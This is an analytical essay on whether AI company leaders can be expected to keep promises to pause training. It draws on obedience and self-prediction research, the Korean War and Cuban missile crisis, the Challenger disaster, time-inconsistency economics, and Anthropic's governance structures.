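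Whether someone resists pressure may depend on who applies it and how. In Milgram's experiments, Haslam and colleagues found that volunteers were less likely to continue giving shocks when the experimenter gave no explicit direction, when he was out of the room, or when two experimenters disagreed. Yet the bluntest orders may work poorly. *Shock treatment* restaged five versions of Milgram's experiment with 14 actors. All of them went beyond 150 volts, but almost all refused to continue after hearing that they had no other choice. An AI leader might similarly resist a crude government threat but give in to a respected investor who asks for one more month of training.

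What happens if a person does nothing unusual also matters. To resist, Milgram's volunteers had to interrupt a procedure already under way, and the women in the interview had to break the normal rules of conversation. In the sums test, honesty was easy because cheating meant deliberately pressing a key. This difference may explain why people overestimated themselves in the first two cases and underestimated themselves in the third, though the experiments also differ in other ways. A training run already in progress resembles Milgram's procedure because it continues until somebody stops it. A release that needs the chief executive's signature is closer to the sums test. If a leader is equally sincere about both, "I would not sign" is therefore a somewhat more believable prediction than "I would halt the run."

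Emotion can make people more or less likely to act morally. Fear kept the women in the interview from objecting, while something like guilt probably kept the students in Toronto honest. If everyone in an AI company regards stopping as a betrayal, shame will push its leader to carry on.

Ethical Systems' *Decision Making* describes research in which a compliance system made people less likely to see a choice as an ethical one, and undesirable behaviour increased. An AI company's safety framework could have the same effect if its leaders come to ask only whether a model has passed the required tests. A framework that requires someone to stop and write down why continuing is safe might have the opposite effect, because continuing would then take effort.

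### Whether knowing about the error helps

People who know about Milgram's experiment may not apply its lesson to themselves. In *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) showed 564 Polish adults a six-minute presentation of the experiment that left out the results, then asked when they and the average person would stop. The 89 who already knew about the experiment thought the average person would stop at 203 volts, compared with 161 among those who had not heard of it. But they expected to stop at 111 volts themselves, which was not statistically different from the 94 volts that the others predicted for themselves.

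In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication*, Mazzocco, Reitler and colleagues (2025) had 414 people read a vivid account of the experiment and predict their own behaviour. Half also read that 65 per cent of the original participants had gone to the last switch. They were chosen at random, because people who have already heard of Milgram may differ from those who have not. The information had no significant effect on the predictions, and most people still predicted much less obedience than Milgram observed.

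The wording may have made this result more likely. The *Basic Instructions for Participants* tell readers that they start to feel uncomfortable and repeatedly ask to stop. Readers then have to say at what voltage, "if any", they would disobey. Having just imagined themselves objecting several times, they may have found it hard to imagine continuing to the end. Still, both halves of the sample read this wording, and the 65 per cent figure should have given the half who saw it a reason to doubt themselves.

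Two further studies, with 1,617 people, used a biomedical task that ended in an animal's death. Participants who knew about obedience research expected others to do more harm, but not to do more themselves. In the second study, they predicted that they would stop earlier. Bø and Sjåstad's attempt to correct the pessimistic error in their sums test had almost no effect. These findings concern predictions, so they leave open whether someone who has studied Milgram would behave better under pressure. But an AI leader who cites the psychology of groupthink or racing in an interview has not shown any special ability to resist either.

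### Students and people in charge

Studies of obedience in adults from outside universities partly answer the objection that students in a laboratory, unlike the head of a company, have no training for such decisions and nothing at stake. Milgram recruited adults from the general public, including a welder, an engineer and a social worker. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* reports interviews with 66 adults aged 26 to 54 who had taken part in a version staged as a television game show. People who were more conscientious and agreeable tended to give stronger shocks. Companies look for these qualities when hiring, and the same qualities could make a senior employee less likely to disrupt a project.

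Experience at work may make more difference. Dungan and colleagues analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act on it, 1,312 had not, and another 601 had told only friends, co-workers or others. The reporting rate was 57 per cent excluding the 601, or 48 per cent counting them as not having reported. Both rates are far above the 9.4 per cent in the Dutch experiment.

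Some of the difference may arise because the employees described their own past conduct, which people tend to remember favourably, and because telling a supervisor about waste is easier than reporting a scientist to a committee. The employees also had more than a few minutes to decide. Even so, the survey is a good reason not to apply the students' 9 per cent to professionals. Employees who cared more about fairness to people outside the organisation were more likely to report, and those who cared more about loyalty were less likely to. A forecaster could look for the same conflict in a leader who talks about duties to humanity and also inspires great devotion to the company.

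Having something at stake could make a leader's prediction of their own behavior more or less accurate. A leader has more reason to think seriously about the choice beforehand, and may suffer publicly for breaking their word. But most of the students in Palermo complied even though they had almost nothing to lose by refusing, and a leader who stands to lose a company by refusing is under much more pressure to comply.

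A more important difference is that AI leaders are in charge, with no experimenter giving them orders. That might put them closer to Milgram's volunteers who set the voltage themselves, of whom 1 in 40 went to the maximum. But a leader can feel pressure from a cause as well as from a superior. Bègue and Vezirian had people write about the good aspects of science before deciding how much of a toxic substance to inject into what they took to be a live fish. Those people were willing to do more harm. AI leaders often believe their work will cure diseases or keep the technology out of worse hands, and that belief could lead them to accept a risk that no one has ordered them to take.

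People also obey less when they are closer to the victim. In Milgram's experiments, 26 of 40 volunteers gave the highest shock when they could neither see the victim nor hear him cry out, compared with 12 of 40 when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. When the victim was a friend or relative, 3 of 20 did. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) suggests that people obey less when they have taught the learner than when they only check his answers. Most people whom a dangerous AI model might harm are strangers to those who build it, so a lab leader's situation is closer to the conditions in which more volunteers obeyed.

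### Using other people's conduct as a guide

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students at Cornell University whether they would buy a daffodil in a charity drive. 83 per cent said they would, and they expected 56 per cent of their peers to do so, but only 43 per cent bought one. The students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and their peers by 13, even though they knew far more about themselves. Epley and Dunning argue that people take account of selfish motives and ordinary habits when they predict others, but think mainly of their own good intentions when they predict themselves.

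What others have actually done is a better guide for a forecaster than what anyone expects them to do. Asking leaders what their rivals would do, and applying the answer to the leaders themselves, would have worked in the daffodil example but not in the sums test, where people were even more wrong about others than about themselves. In Milgram's case, it would have helped only a little. Even the Poles who knew of his work expected the average person to stop at 203 volts, when most people in the standard version went to 450.

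Of the Palermo students who were alone with the experimenter, 21 per cent refused, so a forecaster who knew this would give any one of them a 21 per cent chance of refusing. If a student says that she would refuse, the forecaster should raise that to at most 24 per cent. This is because 86 per cent of students say so, and even if they include everyone who would really refuse, only 21 in 86 will do it. The likelihood ratio is at most about 1.2. For the Dutch students who said they would report the experimenter, the same calculation gives at most 15 per cent, up from 9.4. Different students made the predictions and faced the choice, so these figures assume that the two groups would have made similar predictions.

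A company's signature on the Seoul pledge is weak evidence of what it will do, as is a student's prediction that they would refuse, because so many others gave the same answer. An answer that most people avoid can be stronger evidence. For example, a leader's statement that they would probably carry on under pressure deserves more attention because most people don't like to believe that about themselves.

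The forecaster still has to choose the right comparison. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 65 per cent of people continued to the end, but only 4 of 40 did so in the version where two other supposed volunteers refused to go on. In Palermo, two students refusing in the same room raised the refusal rate from 21 to 76 per cent, while news that an absent student had refused made no clear difference. This suggests that two senior colleagues objecting in a meeting may do more to make an AI company's leader stop than a report that a rival has paused. A forecaster should therefore find out who else will be present when the decision is made before relying on a leader's promise to resist pressure.

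## Leaders facing choices without precedent

Most of the people in these experiments had no authority and only a few minutes to decide. Heads of government might predict their own conduct better, because they regularly make hard choices and have staff who plan for emergencies. The Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis offer a test of this. The American government had said publicly before the Korean War which parts of the Pacific it would defend, and before the missile crisis which weapons it would not tolerate in Cuba. Minutes and tapes record what its leaders said once they had to choose.

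A choice is unprecedented when the person making it has never faced one like it and what they were told beforehand left out something that turns out to matter. A surgeon's first appendectomy meets only the first condition, because textbooks and colleagues can tell her almost everything that will affect the operation. When both conditions hold, people have little to go on except their intentions. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) argues that people already give their current intentions too much weight and allow too little for obstacles and competing demands. In a familiar situation, they can correct for this by remembering what got in the way last time.

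Altman has paused training once after a security breach, so doing so again would have a precedent, but giving up a finished model that would put OpenAI years ahead of its rivals would be unprecedented for him.

### Korea, 1950

American officials had considered an invasion of South Korea but made no plans to fight one. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, saw little strategic interest in keeping troops and bases there, according to a statement by President Harry Truman (Truman Library, 1952). In June 1949, as the last American combat troops were leaving, the Army sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum on the implications of a full-scale attack from the north, according to a chapter of the Army's official history (Korean War Online, *National Defense and the United States Army*). A year later, the only American plan in case of an invasion was to evacuate US citizens,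 according to another chapter (Korean War Online, *The Communist Challenge*).

Secretary of State Dean Acheson made the strategy public in January 1950. *Crisis in Asia* (Acheson, 1950) described a "defensive perimeter" that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan and the Ryukyus to the Philippines. Korea lay outside it. Acheson said that "no person can guarantee" the other areas of the Pacific against attack, and that the people attacked would have to resist first and then rely on the United Nations.

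North Korea invaded on 25 June. When Truman met his advisers that evening, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that "we must draw the line somewhere", according to the Department of State's minutes, *Korean Situation* (1950). Truman agreed, and approved supplies for the South Koreans and air cover for the evacuation. But Bradley and the Army secretary doubted that sending ground troops was wise, and the defense secretary opposed it. The next evening Truman approved full air and naval support south of the border. He also said "I don't want to go to war", according to the department's minutes of that meeting. On 30 June he authorised ground troops.

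The historian Ernest May's distinction between calculated and axiomatic policies helps to explain this reversal. A calculated policy comes from weighing the costs and benefits of a particular case. An axiomatic policy follows from a general principle that leaders treat as settled, usually a lesson they have taken from history. American planners had calculated that Korea was worth very little to US military security. When the attack came, Truman and some of his advisers saw an aggressor testing whether anyone would resist, as Hitler had done in the 1930s. Their axiom was that giving way to aggression leads to a larger war.

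The political scientist Alexander George reached a similar view in *U.S. Reaction to North Korean Aggression*, which drew on newspapers and Senate hearings. He found no sign that anyone had suddenly discovered a military value in Korea. American leaders acted because they feared the consequences of doing nothing. Their planners had imagined the invasion but had not allowed for that fear, because they hadn't considered how the invasion would look to people who remembered the 1930s.

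The axiom may have been wrong. George suggests that the comparison with Hitler led officials to exaggerate the danger of staying out, since the diplomat George Kennan, whose analysis many of them knew, thought easy successes did not tempt Soviet leaders to act recklessly. But a forecaster mainly needs to know whether a leader believes the axiom. In early 1950, a forecaster might have learned more by asking Truman what had caused the Second World War than by reading his defence plans.

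Even that would not have been enough, because Truman had recently let the Communists win in China without sending troops. A forecaster also had to guess that he would see a tank attack across a border as a repeat of the 1930s, though he had not seen China's civil war that way. AI leaders have axioms too, such as the belief that authoritarian states will build the most powerful systems if American companies stop. A leader may accept a danger threshold as a technical matter and then, once a model crosses it, see the decision as one about China. A forecaster should therefore record a leader's convictions about rivals and history as well as the leader's safety commitments.

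Acheson's speech is a less clear-cut failure of prediction than the plans. He left room for action through the United Nations, and said that abandoning aid to South Korea halfway would be "utter defeatism and utter madness". Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, argues that Acheson wanted to get that aid through Congress and to warn South Korea's president against attacking the north. Acheson later denied that he had excluded Korea. People who remembered only the perimeter were more surprised in June than the full speech justified.

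The Soviet leader Joseph Stalin also had to forecast what the United States would do. Matray concludes from Soviet documents that the speech had little if any effect on him, and that he worried about American intervention until the war began, yet approved the invasion that April anyway. Other historians, relying on an interview with a former Soviet official, think the speech influenced him considerably. If Matray is right, Stalin was correct to distrust the apparent meaning of the speech but still made a decision that Matray calls a mistake.

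### The Cuban missile crisis

In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy was under pressure over Soviet arms shipments to Cuba. In a Gallup poll that month, 94 per cent of respondents had heard about US troubles with Cuba, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. Kennedy publicly drew a line between ground-to-ground missiles and anti-aircraft missiles, which he regarded as defensive, and warned that the United States would act if Cuba became an offensive base. On 16 October he learned that the Soviet Union was installing medium-range nuclear missiles there.

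Kennedy taped that evening's meeting with his advisers. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, shows him admitting that few of them had expected the Soviets to put missiles in Cuba. A September intelligence estimate had also judged such a move incompatible with Soviet practice. So when Kennedy issued his warning, he didn't much expect to have to carry it out.

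McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said the government was "very hard locked on" to its public warnings. Leaving those aside, he asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the Joint Chiefs thought the change was substantial, but his own view was "Not at all." Kennedy too seemed to doubt that the missiles mattered much militarily, since the Soviets already had enough to "blow us up". Later in the meeting he said, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But he had declared that the United States would not allow the missiles, and he thought that doing nothing after that would increase the risks.

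Kennedy's warning changed his choice about the missiles. Without it, he could have treated them as a small addition to a danger the country already lived with. Once he had given it, tolerating them would also have shown that he did not mean what he said.

It is hard to tell how much of Kennedy's response the warning caused. An exasperated remark on the first day of a crisis doesn't prove that he would have accepted the missiles if he had kept quiet in September. His brother Robert feared that Cuba would use them to threaten the United States over Latin America, and General Maxwell Taylor said that missiles in Cuba meant far more to Americans than missiles in the Soviet Union. The public alarm that had led Kennedy to give the warning would also have pushed him to act on it. A forecaster in September did not need to separate these causes, because the warning was a good reason to expect a forceful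 response whether it bound Kennedy or only reflected the pressure he was under.

It was a poor guide to the form the response would take. Most of the discussion on 16 October was about air strikes. Bundy liked the idea of a small strike, partly because it would do no more than the government had threatened. McNamara described a blockade against further weapons but said it had major defects. Six days later, in a televised address reproduced by The History Place, Kennedy cited his September warnings and announced a blockade. Anyone relying on the tone of the first day's meetings would probably have predicted bombing.

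Kennedy's statement constrained him more than Acheson's constrained Truman, partly because Kennedy had said what he would not tolerate, so everyone would notice if he tolerated it. Acheson had only declined to give a guarantee, so Truman broke no promise by defending a country without one. A company that says it has no plans to train a much larger model has made a statement like Acheson's, and can train one later with little damage to its reputation. A company that says it will stop if a model does some particular thing is closer to Kennedy's position, but only if outsiders can see whether the model has done it. Aerial photographs provided that evidence in Cuba, whereas an AI company often runs the test on its own model and interprets the result itself.

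### Negotiators who expected to fight harder

People can also be wrong about how competition will change them. In Diekmann, Tenbrunsel and Galinsky's *From self-prediction to self-defeat* (2003), people predicted that they would negotiate more competitively against a very competitive opponent than against a less competitive one.

In two further studies of real negotiations, the opposite happened. People who expected a very competitive opponent set less aggressive reservation prices (the worst price they would accept) and made less demanding offers. The negotiators got the direction of the change wrong, whereas people in the sums test misjudged how much they would cheat.

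One possible reason is that standing up to a bully is easy to imagine before the talks start, but people about to face one look for a deal they think they can get. Diekmann and colleagues also describe the expectation as self-fulfilling. If I expect you to be tough and so ask for little, you will probably get a good deal, and I will conclude that I was right about you.

These results matter for an AI race because leaders' stated plans often depend on their rivals. A chief executive might say she would insist on strict inspections in any joint slowdown, especially with a ruthless rival. The experiments suggest that she may ask for less from the company she trusts least. If she opens with weak terms, the rival has no reason to offer stronger ones.

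The analogy is weaker when nobody is negotiating. A company can respond to a fast rival by training faster, without the rival's agreement, and the experiments included nothing like that. Being less competitive might then mean falling behind or dropping out, which could make the race safer. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect AI leaders to race less than they say, but they are a reason to doubt any leader who is sure how a rival's aggression will affect them, whether they expect to hold firm on safety or to match the rival's speed.

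### Tests that arrive in small steps

Kennedy knew that the moment he had warned about had come because an adviser showed him photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. That evening he worried about a slower danger, in which the Soviets, once the missiles were in place, would build up their air bases and keep adding more. A leader who has promised to act at a decisive moment may never recognise it if it comes gradually.

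Truman's decision in Korea was partly of this kind, although it took less than a week. He approved supplies, then air and naval support, then ground troops. George found no evidence that officials had estimated at the start how large a force they would need. He thinks they would probably have looked harder for alternatives if they had foreseen its size. Nobody asked Truman on the first evening whether he wanted to fight a major land war in Asia, and American forces were already in combat by the time that question came up.

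Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested a related effect in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). Volunteers checked another person's estimates of the money in jars of pennies, and were less likely to object when the estimates became inflated gradually than when they jumped all at once. Gino and Bazerman attribute this at least partly to the volunteers' failure to notice slow change. The result calls for some caution because a Harvard investigation later concluded that Gino had manipulated data in four other papers, which she denies. But it fits with Milgram's experiment, in which each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the last.

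Professionals can make the same error with lives at stake. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the original design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. In 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a safety margin, and kept flying. Each time a later flight brought more erosion, the engineers judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

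Vaughan found that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's rules, and that each decision looked reasonable to the people making it. She rejects the common view that they knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers then withdrew the advice. If someone had asked those managers in 1980 whether they would fly a shuttle whose seals were burning, they would probably have said no and meant it.

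The same thing could happen to an AI leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she promises not to release any model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. She compares each new model with the previous one, and accepts an increase of one percentage point because the previous one did no harm. Starting from almost nothing, she reaches 5 per cent after five models without ever considering whether to accept a 5 per cent risk. A forecaster who asks only whether she is sincere and brave will miss this, because she has not lied or given way to fear or temptation.

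The drift would be less likely if she compared each new model directly with a written limit, so that the last model's harmless record didn't lead her to move the limit. A sudden event, such as the July 2026 breach at OpenAI, would also make it less likely. If the agents' behaviour had instead become slightly worse with every release, a pause might never have seemed necessary.

Earlier, smaller steps of the same kind can also improve a prediction. A company that has held back several models for a few weeks each has learned how delay affects its customers, staff and investors, so a longer delay would have some precedent.

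### What famous cases leave out

Writers choose cases such as Korea and Challenger because the outcome was a surprise or a disaster. They rarely write about a government that said it would stay out of a war and then stayed out, or an engineering team that noticed a slow change and grounded the aircraft. Even in Acheson's speech, the promises to defend Japan and the Philippines get little attention. Nobody invaded either country, so those promises were never tested.

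The same selection bias affects the Manhattan Project and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, which writers on AI often cite as evidence of what scientists will or won't refuse to do. Someone who wanted to show that leaders keep their word could compile an equally impressive list of examples. To learn how often leaders do, researchers have to choose the statements before finding out what happened, as political scientists do with election pledges. Truman's reversal refutes the idea that experienced leaders always act as their plans suggest, but a forecaster can't infer from it whether they do so 90% or 40% of the time.

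## When a promise stops paying, and what can bind a later choice

A leader who sincerely promises to pause, and knows exactly how they behave under pressure, may still break the promise if keeping it is no longer worthwhile when the time comes. Better self-knowledge doesn't prevent this, but serious consequences for breaking the promise might.

Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that is best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the problem famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government builds the dams, and people who foresee this build anyway. The government has no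 way to make its refusal believable, even though nobody in the example misjudges anything.

### A promise to pause, in numbers

Suppose a leader promises to pause training if a model looks dangerous. Let D be the harm a catastrophe would do, r the amount by which pausing lowers its probability, and c what the pause costs her company. Pausing then reduces the expected harm by r × D and costs the company c. The numbers below are invented.

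| | When she promises | When a rival is close |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in probability (r) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harm from a catastrophe (D) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gain from pausing (r × D) | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of pausing (c) | 10 | 15 |
| Net value of pausing | +10 | −10 |

She fears a catastrophe as much as before, because D has not changed. But pausing alone would now do less to prevent one, because the rival may soon build an equally dangerous model. She would also lose more by pausing, because customers and staff can go to the rival. She would still pause if breaking the promise carried a penalty above 10. If she had an even chance of hiding the breach, the penalty would have to be above 20.

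An unqualified promise to pause may be worth more to her when she makes it than a promise to pause only if no rival is close, because it attracts recruits or calms regulators. Suppose that benefit is worth 12. Even if she were certain that a rival would be close, promising and then pausing would be worth 12 − 10 = 2, which is better than promising nothing. Once the recruits have joined, she keeps the 12 whatever she does, so continuing again beats pausing by 10. This is Kydland and Prescott's problem in its strict form, and she can foresee all of it when she makes the promise.

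The model leaves out a good deal. Nobody knows r or D, so a leader who wants to continue can choose convenient estimates. When pausing costs 15, it is the better choice if r is above 1.5 per cent, but test results will rarely show whether r is 0.5 or 1.5 per cent. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so a leader who counted only the company's share would see much less reason to pause from the start. But some people hate to break their word, which works like a penalty that nobody has to enforce.

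The value of r can be negative, because a leader who thinks the rival is more reckless may believe that pausing would make a catastrophe more likely. In that case, the worse she thinks a catastrophe would be, the more she will want to continue. So a forecaster should not assume that a leader who talks vividly about catastrophe is more likely to pause, since that depends on who she thinks would build the technology instead.

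The model also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If her pause led the rival to pause too, r might return to 2 per cent and c to 10, and she would keep her promise without any penalty. An agreement or law that binds both companies could have the same effect.

### Telling changed incentives from misprediction

The two kinds of failure usually look the same from outside, because in both a leader said the company would stop and it carried on. The leader's explanation doesn't help much, since someone who gave in to fear or excitement will also say the situation had changed.

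An outsider can foresee a change in incentives without knowing anything about the leader's character. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), for example, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at the time of Anthropic's October filing, Google could also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic has to pay for its computers whether or not it is training on them, so a pause that cut revenue would hurt the company more now than when it was small.

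But Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, according to Zinner, which would cover more than a year and a half of commitments at that rate. It can also keep selling its existing models while it delays the next one. An outsider could therefore have predicted that Anthropic could afford a delay of several weeks but would find a long halt to sales very hard to bear. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November is consistent with that prediction and can be explained without assuming anything about his courage.

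By contrast, the students in Palermo who wrote the dishonest recruiting message had almost nothing to gain from it. Anyone judging only by their incentives would have expected them to refuse. When people break their word even though keeping it would have benefited them, the more likely explanation is that they mispredicted their own behavior.

A change in incentives also tends to affect companies in the same position similarly, whatever their leaders' temperaments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different leaders, yet all four weakened or voided earlier pause pledges, which points to the race as a common cause. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a strong enough situation can also make nearly everyone predict wrongly in the same direction, as it did in Palermo.

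What leaders ask for beforehand can also help predict their behavior. A leader who expects to be tempted by a rival's progress has a reason to want an escape clause or a law that covers the rival, while one who is merely overconfident sees no need for either. Amodei's proposals for industry-wide rules suggest that he has at least noticed the incentive problem.

The distinction affects which remedies a forecaster should expect to help. Rest, rehearsal and experience may reduce misprediction, but they will only help leaders notice sooner when keeping a promise is no longer in their interest.

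### Cheap talk, tied hands and sunk costs

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or go back on without losing anything. It can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. Air traffic control can believe a pilot who reports her altitude because both want to avoid a collision. But an AI leader may want to head off regulation, and so has a reason to tell legislators that the company would stop if its models became dangerous, whether or not it would. The legislators therefore learn little from the statement.

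A costly signal is a statement or act with consequences that would deter someone who didn't mean it. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it gives its enemy good reason to believe it won't retreat.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can back up their words. They can sink costs by spending money they cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they back down, as Kennedy did when he publicly warned against missiles in Cuba.

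Sunk costs and tied hands affect a forecast differently. Anthropic incurred a sunk cost when it held back its first Claude model for about six months. The delay is evidence of what its leaders valued, but it gives them no new reason to pause next time, because they can't recover the lost months. A public promise with a clear condition ties their hands, because they are penalized only if they break it. In the worked example, a sunk cost lowers the value of pausing and of continuing by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 10. Tied hands lower only the value of continuing, which could make even an insincere leader pause.

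A promise ties a leader's hands only if an audience will punish a breach. In his November essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's employees as such an audience. He writes that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If he is right, the company could lose staff if it dropped such a practice. But if every company weakens the same pledge, a disappointed researcher gains little by moving, so the penalty may shrink just when a leader most wants to break the promise.

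Investors can sue over a misleading share prospectus but not over a hopeful essay, yet the prospectus is not always the better guide to what a company will do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October prospectus as meaning that it would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also took its core business plan to be using AI to build better AI. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. A company has to warn investors about many possible misfortunes in its prospectus, which gives it a reason to play down expensive good deeds there. The delay was short, though, so Mowshowitz may still prove right about any larger slowdown.

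### If-then plans and advance statements

A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that makes a later choice harder or more expensive to change. To judge one, a forecaster needs to ask who can waive it, how quickly, what they would lose by doing so, and who would know. Coleridge's porters did badly on all of these, because he could overrule them himself within hours by paying a few more porters.

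The simplest device is a mental plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", which psychologists call an implementation intention. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 74 per cent of people without one. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome.

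These plans mainly help people who want to do something but forget, hesitate or miss the opportunity. They could help an AI leader because a named trigger makes it harder to drift past a danger threshold in small steps. But the person who made the plan can drop it at any moment, without penalty and without anyone else finding out, so it does little to bind a leader who notices the trigger and no longer wants to act on it. Most of the studies are also of individuals pursuing their own goals, so a company's if-then commitment may not benefit in the same way.

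Even asking people what they will do can change what they do. Wood, Conner and colleagues pooled 116 tests of this in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of a group who do something from 50 to about 60 per cent. In one study they describe, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent.

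The effect of asking was larger for students and for actions that were easy, desirable and less risky. Halting a training run is neither easy nor safe for the person who orders it, so asking a chief executive about it probably changes the outcome very little. Wood and colleagues also cite evidence that self-predictions track later behaviour better than intentions do, perhaps because people consider what is feasible as well as what they want when predicting. "What do you think you would actually do?" is therefore a more useful question for a leader than "What do you intend to do?"

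Writing down a standard in advance can backfire. In experiments reported in *Mis-Nudging Morality*, students earned 25 cents for listening to an unpleasant noise for 67 seconds. They then listened for 285 seconds and privately took whatever they thought they deserved from a bowl of quarters. At the original rate, the longer task was worth about $1.06. Students who went straight to the bowl took $1.03 on average, while those who first wrote down what they should be paid took $2.35. Of 40 MBA students who read about the set-up, 37 expected the written statement to be better at stopping people from taking too much.

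The written figures averaged $3.65, so people took less than they had said they deserved but more than they would have taken without saying anything. The proposed explanation is that when they wrote the figure, they did not imagine how guilty they would feel with the coins in their hands, and they then used the inflated figure as a guide. In an online version with 300 students, the median amount taken was 75 cents among those who made no statement and $2.75 among those who typed a figure first. A third group stated their figure by clicking on virtual quarters one at a time, which was more like taking the money, and their median was 88 cents.

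An AI company could make the same mistake if it set its risk limit before it had a dangerous model. Staff might choose a looser limit than they would tolerate with alarming test results in front of them. They might then feel that the risk was acceptable because it fell within the limit, just as the students who took more did not report feeling guiltier. Setting the limit during a realistic exercise with mock test results might help the way the virtual coins did.

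The error could also run the other way. *Mis-Nudging Morality* notes that people who pledge money to charity may underestimate what giving will cost them, in which case an abstract pledge could raise donations. A promise to pause is more like a charity pledge than a wage claim, because the speaker has to give something up later. Even if leaders promise more than they would otherwise do when the time comes, the promise might still bring them closer to doing it.

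### Published policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in 2023, describes the safeguards its models need at given capability levels. Outsiders can compare each version of a published policy with the last, which they can't do with a private plan. But the company that wrote the policy can usually still change it, as Anthropic did when it revised the RSP's commitment to pause.

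A revised policy can take effect as soon as the company approves it, and the main damage is to the company's reputation. That damage is easier to tolerate if the change comes before any model reaches the threshold for a pause, because critics can then point only to altered wording, not to a danger the company ignored. Executives who see the threshold approaching therefore have a reason to revise the policy early. A forecaster who wants to predict whether a company will pause two years from now should first estimate whether its policy will still require a pause.

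Staff who wrote the policy may defend it, and someone has to explain any change. But a company that interprets its own tests can avoid pausing without changing the policy, by interpreting the results leniently. Outsiders would notice a change to the policy much sooner than a lenient interpretation.

### Boards and trusts

A company can also give the decision to people who gain nothing by continuing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most ambitious attempt. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five members who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

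Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes how the trust and the seven co-founders divide control. The trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Zinner puts that majority at four of seven directors. A company owned by the co-founders holds another single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither share pays any profits. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the share sale had closed.

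The trustees cannot order a pause themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to rely on directors to order the pause or replace the chief executive, and might first have to replace the directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) states more broadly that the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer using the name loops, describes a narrower power in the pre-listing charter. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the directors the trust had chosen could act.

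The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but in early October 2026 it had chosen only three of the six directors, because one of its four seats had been empty since May, according to loops. Shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive usually had the deciding vote in a tie, so Dario Amodei could have decided the outcome if the board had split evenly over a pause that month.

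The trust is also not permanent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. It called this a failsafe for stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited the same provision as a reason to doubt that the trust could resist stockholders. Loops found no such override in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

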